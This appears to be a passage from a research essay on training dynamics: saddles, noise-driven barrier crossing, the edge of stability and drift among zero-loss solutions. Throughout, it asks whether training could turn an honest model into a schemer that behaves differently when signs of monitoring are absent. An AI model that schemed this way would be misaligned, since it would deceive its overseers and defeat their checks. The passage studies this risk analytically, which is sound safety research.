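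Furman and colleagues trace a possible cause to a network they describe as "halfway" to the solution. Every entry in it is 1/2, and it gives both answers equal weight whatever the input. Call its parameters θ₀. This point is a saddle of order at least n/2, which means that close to θ₀

L(θ) ≥ L(θ₀) − C·‖θ − θ₀‖^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C. With 32 inputs the exponent is 17, so moving a distance of 0.1 in the best possible direction lowers the loss by at most C × 10⁻¹⁷. A way down exists, but near the start it is almost perfectly flat.

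To see what this does to training time, let s be the distance travelled along the way down, and suppose that the loss falls as sᵏ/k. Gradient descent with very small steps then moves at the speed

ds/dt = sᵏ⁻¹

At an ordinary saddle, k = 2 and the speed is proportional to the distance already travelled, so the network escapes exponentially fast. The table shows how long the network takes to get from s = 0.01 to s = 1.

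| k | Time to escape |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | about 5,000 |
| 17 | about 7 × 10²⁸ |

Furman and colleagues do not prove that these saddles are the reason parity is hard. They also note that a saddle's high order alone may not make SGD slow, because noise moves the network too. For SGD to be slow, the way out may also have to be hard to find by chance. Their theorems nevertheless show that a barrier-free path can exist from every imperfect network while gradient descent takes impractically long to follow it. Similarly, Kuditipudi and colleagues note that mode connectivity makes a search unlikely to get completely stuck but doesn't imply that the search is efficient.

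### What a free path means for scheming

If an honest model and a schemer earn the same reward, a low-loss path between them is plausible, since such paths have been found between networks that use different cues. But if the path is level, nothing pushes training along it. The path that Kuditipudi and colleagues construct builds a complete second network inside the first while the second network's outgoing connections are zero. Meanwhile, the loss gradient on its incoming connections is also zero, so nothing guides its construction, and weight decay would tend to erase it.

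If the schemer would get more reward, as in the "nearest max-reward goal" story, the saddle points are the closer comparison. In the tree model, a network at a saddle point leaves part of its capacity unused. Furman and colleagues construct a way out by changing a connected group of N nodes together. Changing all of them by an amount t lowers the loss in proportion to t^N, but changing only some of them has no effect on the output. The incrementalism objection describes a similar situation, in which scheming increases reward only once all its parts are in place.

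Suppose scheming needs four parts, among them a long-term goal and an understanding of training, and the extra reward is the product of their strengths. If each has a strength of 0.01, the slope for any one of them is 0.01³, or one millionth. The region is then a plateau, and a detour doesn't help because there is no barrier to go around. If three parts are already at full strength, the slope for the fourth is 1, and ordinary gradient descent builds it quickly.

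On this view, whether training reaches scheming depends on how many parts are still missing when the reward for scheming comes within reach. In the tree model, when several separate groups of nodes each offer a way out, the smallest group offers the steepest one. If language models behave similarly, training would tend to reach first the rewarded strategy with the fewest missing parts, which could well be reward-seeking rather than scheming.

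## The view that gradient noise and large steps carry training over barriers

If gradient noise or large steps can sometimes carry training over a barrier, training doesn't need a path around it. If either effect is strong enough, the low reward of a partly formed schemer only delays scheming.

### Escape by random kicks

The standard account comes from physics and chemistry. Heat at temperature T shakes a particle in a hollow, and the particle gets out over a barrier of height ΔE at a rate proportional to exp(−ΔE/T). For a neural network, loss takes the place of energy and gradient noise takes the place of heat. With small steps, SGD behaves roughly like

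dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηΣ) dW

where dW stands for independent random kicks and Σ is the variance of the batch gradient. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides this variance by B. If the noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction, SGD would have an effective temperature

T = c · η/B

for some constant c, and the network would cross a barrier of height ΔL at a rate proportional to exp(−ΔL/T).

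The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to temperature. With a barrier of 0.1 and T = 0.005, the factor is exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles T, which raises the factor to exp(−10), or about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the network had one chance to escape at each step, the typical wait would fall from about 500 million steps to about 22,000. Low barriers hardly matter, because a barrier of 0.01 at the original temperature gives a factor of 0.14. So if a partly formed schemer lost only a little reward, noise could plausibly take training past that stage.

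But noise mostly carries a network over the lowest barriers around it, whatever lies on the other side. At T = 0.005, a network crosses a barrier of 0.10 about 55 times as often as a barrier of 0.12. For noise to turn an honest model into a schemer, the schemer would have to lie behind one of the lowest barriers around the honest model, in a space with billions of directions.

### Why gradient noise is not like heat

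The noise in SGD depends on where the network is. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) pointed out that this contradicts the assumption of a constant temperature. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, worked out the consequences for a squared-error loss. Near a minimum they found

Σ(θ) ≈ (2L(θ)/B) · H

where H is the matrix of curvatures at the minimum. The noise is proportional to the loss, because each example's gradient is proportional to the network's error on that example. When all the errors are small, the batches have little to disagree about. The noise is also strongest in steep directions and almost absent in flat ones.

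This gives a different escape rate. Leaving out a factor that depends only on curvature, it is

(L_top / L_min)^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

where L_min is the loss at the minimum, L_top is the loss at the top of the barrier, h is the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape, and n is the number of directions with substantial curvature. The rate depends on the ratio of the two losses, so the same barrier is much harder to cross from a better minimum. Take B = 10, η = 0.01, h = 100 and n = 9, which makes the exponent −6.5, and a barrier 0.1 high. From a minimum with a loss of 0.035, the factor is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. From a minimum with a loss of 0.001, it is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. At zero loss there is no noise and the network cannot escape over any barrier, whatever slow movement remains possible among solutions close to zero loss.

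Mori and colleagues timed how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold, first in linear regression and then in a network with ten hidden neurons that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They did not observe networks moving from one minimum to another. The waiting times followed the predicted power law, but for the network, the researchers could only estimate n as about 10 and chose n = 9 because it fitted the results.

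An earlier experiment on image classifiers also suggests that SGD's gradient noise acts differently from isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. *A Walk with SGD* (Xing, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) trained networks with the full gradient plus isotropic noise. The networks travelled far from their starting points and got stuck at a higher training loss than networks trained without noise. Lowering the learning rate or removing the noise did not get them moving again, but switching to ordinary SGD did.

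Gradient noise shrinks as the loss falls, so it is less likely to carry a model that already does well in training over a barrier. Similarly, in reinforcement learning with GRPO, a group of answers that all earn full reward produces no reward-driven update, and so no noise. Pretraining is different because text is partly unpredictable, so the loss never gets near zero and the noise persists. The Adam optimizer divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so weaker noise does not necessarily mean smaller random steps.

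### Steps too long for the valley

Even without noise, a large step can raise the loss. In a valley with the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01. If S is 190, the multiplier is −0.9, so the network jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom each time. If S is 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 20 steps the network is almost seven times as far from the bottom as it started. The loss rises when S is greater than 2/η, which is 200 here.

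Training often runs right at this threshold, a regime known as the edge of stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe how it arises in gradient descent on the full dataset:

1. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, rises as the network learns. No theory yet explains why.
2. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the network starts to swing across the valley in ever wider jumps, and the loss goes up.
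3. The wide swings push the network towards less sharp regions, until the sharpness is back below 2/η.
4. The swings die down, the sharpness rises again, and the cycle repeats.

A quadratic approximation of the valley omits the term that pushes training towards less sharp regions. At a distance x from the bottom, the gradient includes an extra ½x²∇S, where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness S rises fastest. Each step against the gradient therefore also reduces the sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of x.

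If the learning rate starts well above the threshold, this can happen in one burst. The loss rises sharply, and the network leaves its basin and settles in a flatter region where steps of that length are stable. This is the catapult effect, summarized in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026). Cohen and colleagues liken the edge of stability, in its simplest form, to a series of catapults.

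A catapult is probably the closest that ordinary training comes to jumping over a barrier, but it selects for low curvature. If two valleys have the same loss but curvatures of 300 and 100, only the one with curvature 100 can hold the network at a learning rate of 0.01. Large steps would therefore favor schemers or honest models, depending on which were in the wider valley.

A temporary rise in the loss does not show that training has crossed a barrier, either. Cohen and colleagues average out the swings and derive an equation for the smoothed path, which they call the central flow. When the network swings in a single direction, the equation is

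dw/dt = −η [ ∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w) ]

where w is the averaged position and σ² is the variance of the swings, which is just large enough to keep the sharpness at 2/η. They prove that the loss along this path never rises. The training curve goes up and down because the network itself is on the valley walls, while its average position keeps moving downhill. The central flow also stays out of regions sharper than 2/η, so raising the learning rate closes off some routes.

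The derivation of the central flow is informal and applies only to training on the full dataset. The flow's predictions closely matched the training paths of several kinds of real networks, but they were less accurate at very high learning rates and after large spikes in the loss.

### Rivers at the bottom of valleys

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, developed a similar picture for language models, this time with gradient noise. They conjecture that the pretraining loss is shaped like a river valley, with steep hillsides and a river that slopes gently downwards between them. The simplest example is

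L(x, y) = ½γx² − y

with a large γ. The loss rises steeply when x moves away from zero in either direction, and falls slowly as y increases.

In their theory, SGD moves along the river at a speed proportional to the learning rate. Noise meanwhile keeps it up on the hillsides, at an average height of about

(d − 1)ησ²/2

above the river, where d is the number of parameters and σ² is the variance of the noise in each direction across the valley. Halving the learning rate halves this extra loss but also halves the speed. This explains why developers can get good results by keeping the learning rate high for most of pretraining and cutting it quickly at the end. The high rate produces fast progress that the extra loss hides, and the cut lets the network drop to the river. *Through the River* (2025) connects this account to several others that describe much the same shape as a ravine or a badly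 conditioned valley.

Moving quickly down a river is different from searching across barriers, because the network follows the river's downward slope and the theory assumes that no noise acts along the river. To test this picture, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and compared the networks they had after 20 and 25 billion tokens. They found no barrier on the straight line between the two, whether they kept the learning rate constant or lowered it between those points. With a constant rate, the loss dipped in the middle of the line, as it would between points on opposite hillsides, and when they lowered the rate, the loss fell smoothly along the line.

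### Looking for barriers along the route

Xing and colleagues had looked for barriers at a much finer scale in 2018. They computed the loss over the full training set at ten points between the parameters before and after a training step, and repeated this for step after step. For most of training, the loss dipped between the two ends of a step, which meant the network was bouncing from one wall of a valley to the other.

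They called the lowest point on each of these short lines the valley floor. When they trained on the full dataset, the floor went steadily down. With SGD it went up and down from one step to the next, so a network that followed the floor closely might have run into barriers, but SGD passed above them. Its height above the floor depended strongly on the learning rate. In the first pass through the data, one image network's average height was 0.0625 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0102 at 0.05. Smaller batches had a different effect from a higher learning rate, making successive steps less likely to undo each other, so the network travelled further.

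The researchers also counted the steps that crossed a barrier, meaning that the loss at some point between the step's start and end was higher than at either. Each pass through the data had 450 steps.

| Network | Pass 1 | Pass 10 | Pass 25 | Pass 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Small digit classifier | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |

The barriers that SGD did cross late in VGG-11's training were small compared with the loss at the time. Xing and colleagues concluded that SGD "almost never crosses any significant barriers", contrary to the common belief that noise helps it jump out of local minima. They did not see the extra crossings they had expected at low learning rates, where the network stays close to the valley floor. They suggested that SGD can probably keep improving in other directions without crossing a barrier.

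This method would miss a slow climb. If a network took a hundred steps to climb a barrier, the loss could rise steadily along each step, and none of them would count as a crossing. The bumps in the floor are also hard to interpret, because they come from different lines through a high-dimensional space, and there may be a level path between two low points that neither line shows.

Comparing networks from much further apart in training helps with the first problem. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues did this in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) for learning-rate restarts, in which the learning rate falls almost to zero, jumps back to its starting value and falls again. Huang and colleagues had claimed in 2017 that each restart lets the network escape one local minimum and settle in another. Gotmare and colleagues trained an image classifier with restarts after 10, 30,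 70 and 150 passes through the data. There were high barriers on the straight lines from the networks at passes 30 and 70 to the network at pass 150. A run without restarts had no barriers between the networks they compared.

Restarts did move the network to the other side of a barrier on the straight line between the networks at passes 70 and 150. But a curve with low training loss also joined these two networks, so training may well have gone around the barrier. Neither network was strictly at a local minimum, and they did not seem to be in separate basins. Gotmare and colleagues therefore found no support for the claim that the network had escaped from several minima.

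### What remains in language model training

These early experiments used small image classifiers, but recent measurements show that language models also train at the edge of stability, though not all the time. Cai, Huang and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026). At each checkpoint, they replaced the real loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for directions that curve downwards, and simulated training at different learning rates. In one example, the simulation was stable at the run's actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate.

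Training was often this close to the threshold while the learning rate was high. After a large enough cut in the learning rate, it moved away from the threshold and stayed away. It also stayed short of the threshold when batches were small. Large batches therefore weaken the random kicks but make instability from long steps more common. Raising the learning rate far beyond its best value made training much more unstable and left the model with a higher final loss, so developers have a reason to avoid doing so.

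Cai and colleagues also found that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction throughout pretraining. After the first phase of training, this downward curvature was less than a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature. But a network with any direction of downward curvature is not at a local minimum, so the picture of a particle trapped in a hollow until a random kick frees it does not describe these models well.

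The optimizer also matters, and developers increasingly use Muon for pretraining. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Muon without momentum on language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. A generalized measure of sharpness still levelled off, as sharpness does at the edge of stability, but it did not determine how successive updates aligned. Larger batches brought consecutive updates closer to pointing in opposite directions, which would mean more movement back and forth in place.

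Kalra and colleagues also studied saved checkpoints of a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For this they used a measure that needs less compute: the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. After an early drop, curvature along the direction of training rose throughout pretraining and mid-training as the learning rate fell. This fits the stability threshold, since smaller steps let a network settle in narrower valleys.

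A falling learning rate also makes escape by noise much less likely. In the earlier example with a barrier of 0.1 and T = 0.005, cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowers the factor from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁸⁷. So if noise carries training over barriers, it does so mostly while the learning rate is high. Noise may matter most at the very start, when small random differences can send runs to different solutions, but a model at that stage has not yet learned anything about its training and could not scheme.

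Large steps can still matter in fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues trained OLMo-2 7B for another billion tokens on different mixtures of mathematics and general web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics and the learning rate was high, the model left the region where its loss on web text was low. It got better at school mathematics problems and worse at a broad test of knowledge. Training on the new data raised the loss on web text, and the learning rate determined by how much.

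Reinforcement learning is the most important stage in many accounts of scheming, but the measurements by Cai, Chen, Kalra and their colleagues do not cover it. Developers commonly use learning rates around 10⁻⁶ in this stage, hundreds of times lower than in pretraining, which alone would make both the kicks and the jumps much smaller. But gradients estimated from a few sampled answers are very noisy, and Adam rescales them, so the effective temperature could be higher than the learning rate suggests. Without direct measurements, it seems reasonable to expect noise to get a model past small dips in reward, but there is little basis for expecting the same with large ones.

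### Where noise tends to take a network

In the escape formula of Mori and colleagues, higher curvature makes a minimum easier to leave. Doubling the curvature in the earlier example from 100 to 200 changes the exponent from −6.5 to −1.5, and the factor for the minimum with a loss of 0.035 rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 0.13. SGD therefore spends more of its time in flat regions. It may be able to reach them without crossing a barrier. Earlier research had linked small batches to flat minima and large batches to sharp ones, but Gotmare and colleagues found a curve of high accuracy connecting networks trained with batches of 100 and 4,000.

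Noise can also make a network simpler. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, study what happens when two interchangeable parts of a network, such as two neurons in the same layer, become nearly identical. Once they are exactly identical, every example gives them the same gradient, so SGD can never separate them. Close to that point, the noise that might pull them apart is already weak. Under certain conditions on the noise and the gradient, the chance that they ever move apart again is at most

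(Y/ε)^α

where Y is their current squared distance, ε is the squared distance that counts as escape, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on those conditions. If Y is a hundredth of ε and α is 0.5, the chance is at most 10%. Ramachandran and Sra give conditions under which the argument extends to Adam, and their experiments on small networks showed groups of units merging in steps. Weight decay also drove the merging.

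The low-loss paths described by Kuditipudi and colleagues need spare neurons. If noise and weight decay tend to merge those neurons, they work against such paths and leave less room for unused scheming machinery to form. But the same bias towards simplicity would help a schemer if its goal turned out to be simpler to represent than an honest model's, as some arguments for scheming assume.

Noise can also carry a network back over a barrier it has crossed. If an honest model and a schemer have the same loss and curvature, with one barrier between them, the escape rates are equal in both directions, and a long enough run would spend about half its time on each side. For schemers to become the usual result, they would need a higher reward, a flatter region, or more routes leading into that region than out of it.

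## The view that training drifts among equally good parameters

If honest models and schemers lie in one connected region of parameter space where reward is the same throughout, small random influences could turn an honest model into a schemer over a long training run, even with nothing favoring the schemer. The idea comes from the theory of neutral evolution in biology.

For this to happen, random influences have to move the parameters along the flat region, and that movement has to change what the model does outside training. Simple examples can easily have one of these features, but having both is harder.

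### Redundancy and untested differences

Two parameter settings can have the same training loss because they are redundant, meaning that they compute the same function on every possible input. Swapping two neurons produces a redundant copy of a network, and so, for many types of neuron, does doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it. Two settings can also have the same loss because the difference between them is untested, meaning that they disagree only on inputs that the training data don't include.

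A schemer and an honest model behave differently in some situation, so they can't be two sets of parameters that compute the same function. Drift among equally good parameters could turn one into the other only by changing behavior that training doesn't test.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out both cases exactly for networks that compute W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Redundancy arises because, for any invertible matrix Q, changing W₁ to QW₁ and W₂ to W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged. Untested differences arise when the training inputs never vary in some direction. The weights applied to that direction can then take any value without changing the training loss. The perfect solutions with the smallest total squared weights give such directions zero weight.

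### Noise that moves a network without changing its function

The smallest redundant network multiplies its input by x and then by y. If the correct output is the input itself, we can write the loss as

L = (xy − 1)²/2

The loss is zero everywhere on the curve xy = 1, and every point on the curve gives the same function. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has y² and x² on its diagonal there, so its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is x² + y². The trace is also the curvature across the valley, since the curvature along it is zero. It is about 16 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1).

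Plain gradient descent leaves a network at (4, 0.25) where it is. Now add label noise, which means that at each step the target is randomly either 1 + δ or 1 − δ. If r is the network's error on that noisy target, the step is

x ← x − ηry  and  y ← y − ηrx

Each step multiplies x² − y² by exactly 1 − η²r². Because the error r is squared, updates in opposite directions don't cancel, and each one brings x and y a little closer together. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, x² − y² halves roughly every 27,000 steps. After 200,000 steps the network is near (1.02, 0.98). The product xy fluctuates around 1 throughout, so the function hasn't changed apart from these fluctuations.

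Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain why this happens in general:

1. Noise kicks the network off the zero-loss set and the slope pulls it back. Within about 1/η steps, this settles into a fluctuation with a width of about √η.
2. The valley is steeper in some places than in others, so the pull back is not exactly at right angles to the set. Averaged over many kicks, a small push remains towards the places where the valley is less steep.
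3. This push moves the network by about η² per step. Nothing opposes it, so after about 1/η² steps the network has moved a substantial distance.

For label noise, the movement in the limit of small learning rates is

dY/dt = −(δ²/4) · ∇ₜ tr(∇²L)

Here Y is the position on the zero-loss set, t is the number of steps times η², and ∇ₜ is the slope along the set. In the example, the formula gives the same rate as the algebra.

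Drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, which is far faster than jumping over barriers. Li, Wang and Arora cite an estimate that SGD with a small learning rate needs at least on the order of exp(1/η) steps to move between basins. Leaving out constants, at a learning rate of 0.01 drift takes 10,000 steps and a jump takes more than 10⁴³. But even drift is slow at the learning rates of around 10⁻⁶ common in reinforcement learning, where 1/η² is a trillion steps. That figure is only a rough guide, because the constants depend on the noise and the curvature and could make drift much faster.

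The noise also has to persist once the network fits its data. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved an early version of the result and noted that it fails for SGD without label noise. They suggested that the randomness of a large, complex training set might have an effect similar to that of label noise. Language data seem a good candidate because they are never fully predictable.

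This kind of drift tends in one direction, unlike neutral drift in biology. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, showed that SGD with label noise ends up at a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The penalty's weight depends on the learning rate, batch size and noise strength.

Redundant movement can also matter later, when the task changes. If the target in the example rises from 1 to 2, the output responds about eight times as fast at (4, 0.25) as at (1, 1). Drift that doesn't change a model's behavior may still affect which changes are easy to make later.

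### Representations that wander

Neuroscientists have seen something similar in brains and call it representational drift. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, the activity that an odor evokes changes over days, although the animal still recognizes the odor. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines the term as a lasting change in how a network represents a task, without any change in how well it performs it.

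*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) found that SGD alone can cause representations to drift. The network learned to reproduce its input, training on one random example per step with a penalty on large weights. Its weights stayed close to the set of best solutions because the slope of the loss pushed them back whenever they moved off it. Along the set, the weights took a random walk that rotated the network's hidden representations without changing its output.

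The gradient has no component along the set until noise pushes the network off it, and that component then grows with the distance from the set. Since that distance is around √η, the average squared distance that the network wanders along the set grows by something like η³ per step. Wandering a substantial distance would then take about 1/η³ steps, or a million at a learning rate of 0.01. A directed drift would take about 10,000, but this network has none because all the rotated versions have equally steep valleys.

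*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) traced some of this drift to inputs that a network learns to ignore, which still add noise to its updates. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that drift in image classifiers and recurrent networks that learned a sequence of tasks was structured rather than diffuse, and that it differed with the method used to protect old knowledge.

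Representations can change greatly in this way. For one task, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden representations form the shape of an elephant. Such changes don't make a model more or less honest as long as its outputs stay the same on every input.

### A difference that noise cannot reach

Now take a network with an untested difference. It receives two cues, u and v, and computes

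f = au + bv

Suppose a model outputs au + bv, and u = v in all the training data. As a loose analogy, u could stand for a request for honest work and v for signs of monitoring, in a training process that monitors every such request. The output on the training data is (a + b)u, so the loss depends only on a + b. If the correct output is u, then setting (a, b) to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) fits the training data perfectly. But when a request arrives without signs of monitoring (u = 1, v = 0), these settings output 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively.

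For an example on which the network has error r, the gradient of the squared loss is

r · u · (1, 1)

The two components are equal for every example, so they are equal for every batch, with or without label noise. Each step therefore changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b keeps its starting value throughout training.

Weight decay does change it. If weight decay multiplies each parameter by 0.9999 at every step, a − b halves about every 6,900 steps, while the loss holds a + b close to 1. The network ends up near (0.5, 0.5), relying about equally on both cues. So weight decay gradually removes any existing lean towards one cue, but doesn't create one in a balanced network.

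Adam can change where training settles, but it doesn't cause drift here. If u = v, Adam changes a and b equally, as SGD does. If v is always twice u, the loss depends on a + 2b. SGD then changes a and b in the proportion 1 to 2, while Adam rescales the two gradients to the same size and so changes a and b equally. Starting from (0, 0), SGD reaches (0.2, 0.4) and Adam reaches (⅓, ⅓), and these two networks treat the cues differently when v is no longer twice u. But Adam's steps all lie along a single line, so once a + 2b has settled, noise only moves the network back and forth around the same point.

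The same reasoning applies to networks of any size. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients. If a small move in some direction doesn't change the loss on any training example, each of those gradients has a zero component in that direction, and so does their average. To first order, then, gradient noise doesn't move the parameters in that direction. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the drift view, because it means noise can't change a disposition that never affects training.

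The qualification "to first order" allows for indirect drift. In the xy network, the noise has no component along the curve while the network is exactly on it. But the noise also pushes the network off the curve, where it does have such a component, and this causes drift. In the au + bv network, the component is zero everywhere, so the noise doesn't cause even this indirect drift.

### When drift changes untested behavior

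Replacing a and b with squares is enough to let noise reach an untested difference. Take

f = p²u + q²v

with p and q positive, and suppose that u = 1 and v = 2 in all the training data and the correct output is 1. The loss is zero wherever p² + 2q² = 1. The trace of the Hessian there is 4p² + 16q², which equals 4 + 8q², so label noise pushes q towards zero.

Suppose the network starts with p² = 0.5 and q² = 0.25, with the same learning rate and noise as before. On an input with u = 1 and v = 0, which never occurs in training, its output is p², which rises from 0.5 to about 0.97 within 20,000 steps. The network goes from relying on both cues to relying almost entirely on one, while its training loss stays near zero apart from fluctuations.

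Li, Wang and Arora proved a result of this kind for a larger version of the model, in which only κ of d input features matter. SGD with label noise recovers the correct rule from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while gradient descent from a large starting point needs a number proportional to d. With fewer examples, gradient descent can fit the training data perfectly and still get other inputs wrong, so drift after zero loss can change what a network does on inputs outside its training data. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports experiments in which SGD with label noise reached a much lower test loss than SGD without it.

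The optimizer also affects where the drift leads. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, showed that Adam also moves along the zero-loss set over about 1/η² steps, but under label noise it lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. In the example this sum is 2p + 4q, which has a minimum at each end of the set. Adam should therefore end up relying on u alone if p starts larger than q, and on v alone if q starts larger, whereas SGD with label noise ends up relying on u in both cases. The prediction for Adam may not carry over to ordinary settings, because the theory assumes that Adam averages squared gradients over about 1/η² steps, which is much longer than usual.

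These examples support the claim that drift can change untested behavior, but the drift is biased towards flatter solutions rather than aimless. Whether this bias favors scheming depends on how sensitive a schemer's reward is to small changes in its parameters. A schemer earns its reward through several steps of reasoning about training, and an error in any step could reduce that reward. This suggests that a schemer sits in a sharper valley than an honest model, so the drift would be away from scheming. But if a schemer's goal is simpler to represent, fewer parameters may need to be exactly right, which would push the drift the other way.

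### The pull towards degenerate regions

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more general measure of how much room a solution has. Around a perfect solution, consider the volume of parameter settings with a loss below ε. As ε shrinks, the volume falls roughly as

ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, and each completely flat direction takes off ½. A region with a low λ is more degenerate, which means that more of its settings are nearly as good as the best.

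Watanabe's main result concerns Bayesian inference, which weights every parameter setting by how well it fits the data. After n data points, a region has a weight of about exp(−nL − λ log n), where L is its loss and λ is its learning coefficient, which is lower for more degenerate regions. If two regions have the same loss and their λ values differ by 1, then after a million data points the more degenerate one has about a million times the weight. SGD, by contrast, moves from one network to the next and may never get near the region with the most weight.

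In August 2026, Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gave a reason to expect noisy training to find such regions anyway. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent plus random kicks that are equally strong in every direction. One case that the paper's analysis covers is the loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, λ is ½ on the x-axis and ¼ on the y-axis. A network that starts on the x-axis moves approximately as

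dx = −(2/x) dt + √2 dW

where dW is a random kick. The first term pulls x towards zero, and the pull grows without limit as x gets smaller. The strip of low loss around the x-axis widens towards the origin, so random kicks tend to carry the network that way. When it reaches the y-axis, it stays there and wanders up and down.

Larsson's general result suggests that a network moves through increasingly degenerate parts of the zero-loss set and ends in the most degenerate part it can reach without leaving the set. The paper derives a candidate for the motion on each part but does not prove that the training process converges to it. The assumption that noise is equally strong in every direction matters even more for scheming. In the au + bv network, such noise would make a − b drift freely, whereas the actual noise of SGD does not change it.

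*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a reinforcement learning run can move in this way. The researchers trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a small grid. The grid has only 14,520 states, so they could compute the policy's exact reward over all of them. The network improved in sudden steps, and its estimated λ rose with each one. Once the mouse went straight to the cheese, the estimate fell gradually in every run, although the policy hardly changed. This late movement looks like drift among nearly redundant parameters. The researchers describe the exact relationship between their Bayesian theory and SGD as an open problem.

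### Whether weights wander in practice

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, tested for neutral drift directly. They trained a network with 83 parameters to distinguish three species of iris. Copies of the network slowly moved apart during training, even when their initial parameters differed by no more than 10⁻¹⁴. Drift along directions that don't affect the loss seemed a natural explanation.

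The researchers tested this view by comparing the total distance each weight travelled with its final distance from its starting value. A weight that takes 10,000 random steps of equal size typically ends up only about 100 steps from where it began, so drifting weights should travel far but end up near their starting values. No weight did this. Final distance from the starting value rose in proportion to total distance travelled, as it would if the weights moved steadily in one direction, and the researchers concluded that "naive neutral drift is an unlikely explanation."

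They suggest growing weights as another cause. The loss they used keeps falling as a network grows more confident, even after it classifies everything correctly, so the weights keep growing. Copies whose weights grow in slightly different directions then get further apart.

This is evidence against aimless wandering in those runs, but it is little evidence about drift under SGD. Danovski and colleagues trained on the full dataset at every step, so there was no gradient noise to produce a random walk, and a weight in a perfectly flat direction would have stayed still. The test also measured weights individually, while a flat direction usually involves many weights changing together. And a directed drift like the one in the xy network could pass the same test, because over a long enough run its displacement grows about as fast as the distance travelled.

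In measurements with SGD, networks keep moving, but often more slowly than a random walk. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, describe the distance a network has moved after t steps as proportional to t^α late in training. An ordinary random walk has α = 0.5, so doubling the distance takes four times as many steps. For small language models that continued training on their original data, α ranged from 0.32 to 0.49. At 0.33, doubling the distance takes about eight times as many steps. For several image classifiers, α was below 0.01, so they had practically stopped moving. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the slowdown to degenerate regions, where a network can spend a long time moving around. Their theory does not cover Adam, and distance in parameter space doesn't measure how much of the movement was redundant.

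A better experiment would start several runs from the same trained network, vary only the order of the data, and compare their behavior on inputs unlike any in training. Drift would matter for scheming only if it changed behavior on such inputs, however far the weights had moved.

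## The view that reinforcement learning drifts between equally rewarded strategies

During reinforcement learning, a model often has several ways of handling the same prompt and picks among them at random. It might solve an equation by algebra in 60% of its answers, solve it by trial and error in 30%, and get it wrong in the other 10%. Both methods earn full reward, so training could shift the model from one to the other without changing its score. Training might shift a model between an honest strategy and a scheming one in the same way.

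Such a shift doesn't have to pass through half-formed schemers. Suppose a model follows strategy A with probability w and strategy B the rest of the time. If the strategies earn average rewards r_A and r_B, the model's expected reward is

w · r_A + (1 − w) · r_B

If both rewards are 1, the expected reward is 1 for every value of w, so the path from "always A" to "always B" is flat. There is no barrier because the model uses either strategy A or strategy B in full each time, whereas averaging the scores of two good models can produce one.

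Noise can also act on differences that don't affect the reward, which it could not do in the au + bv network. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of everything in a successful answer, including the reasoning that led to it. If equally rewarded answers contain different kinds of reasoning, a batch that happens to include more of one kind makes that kind more likely.

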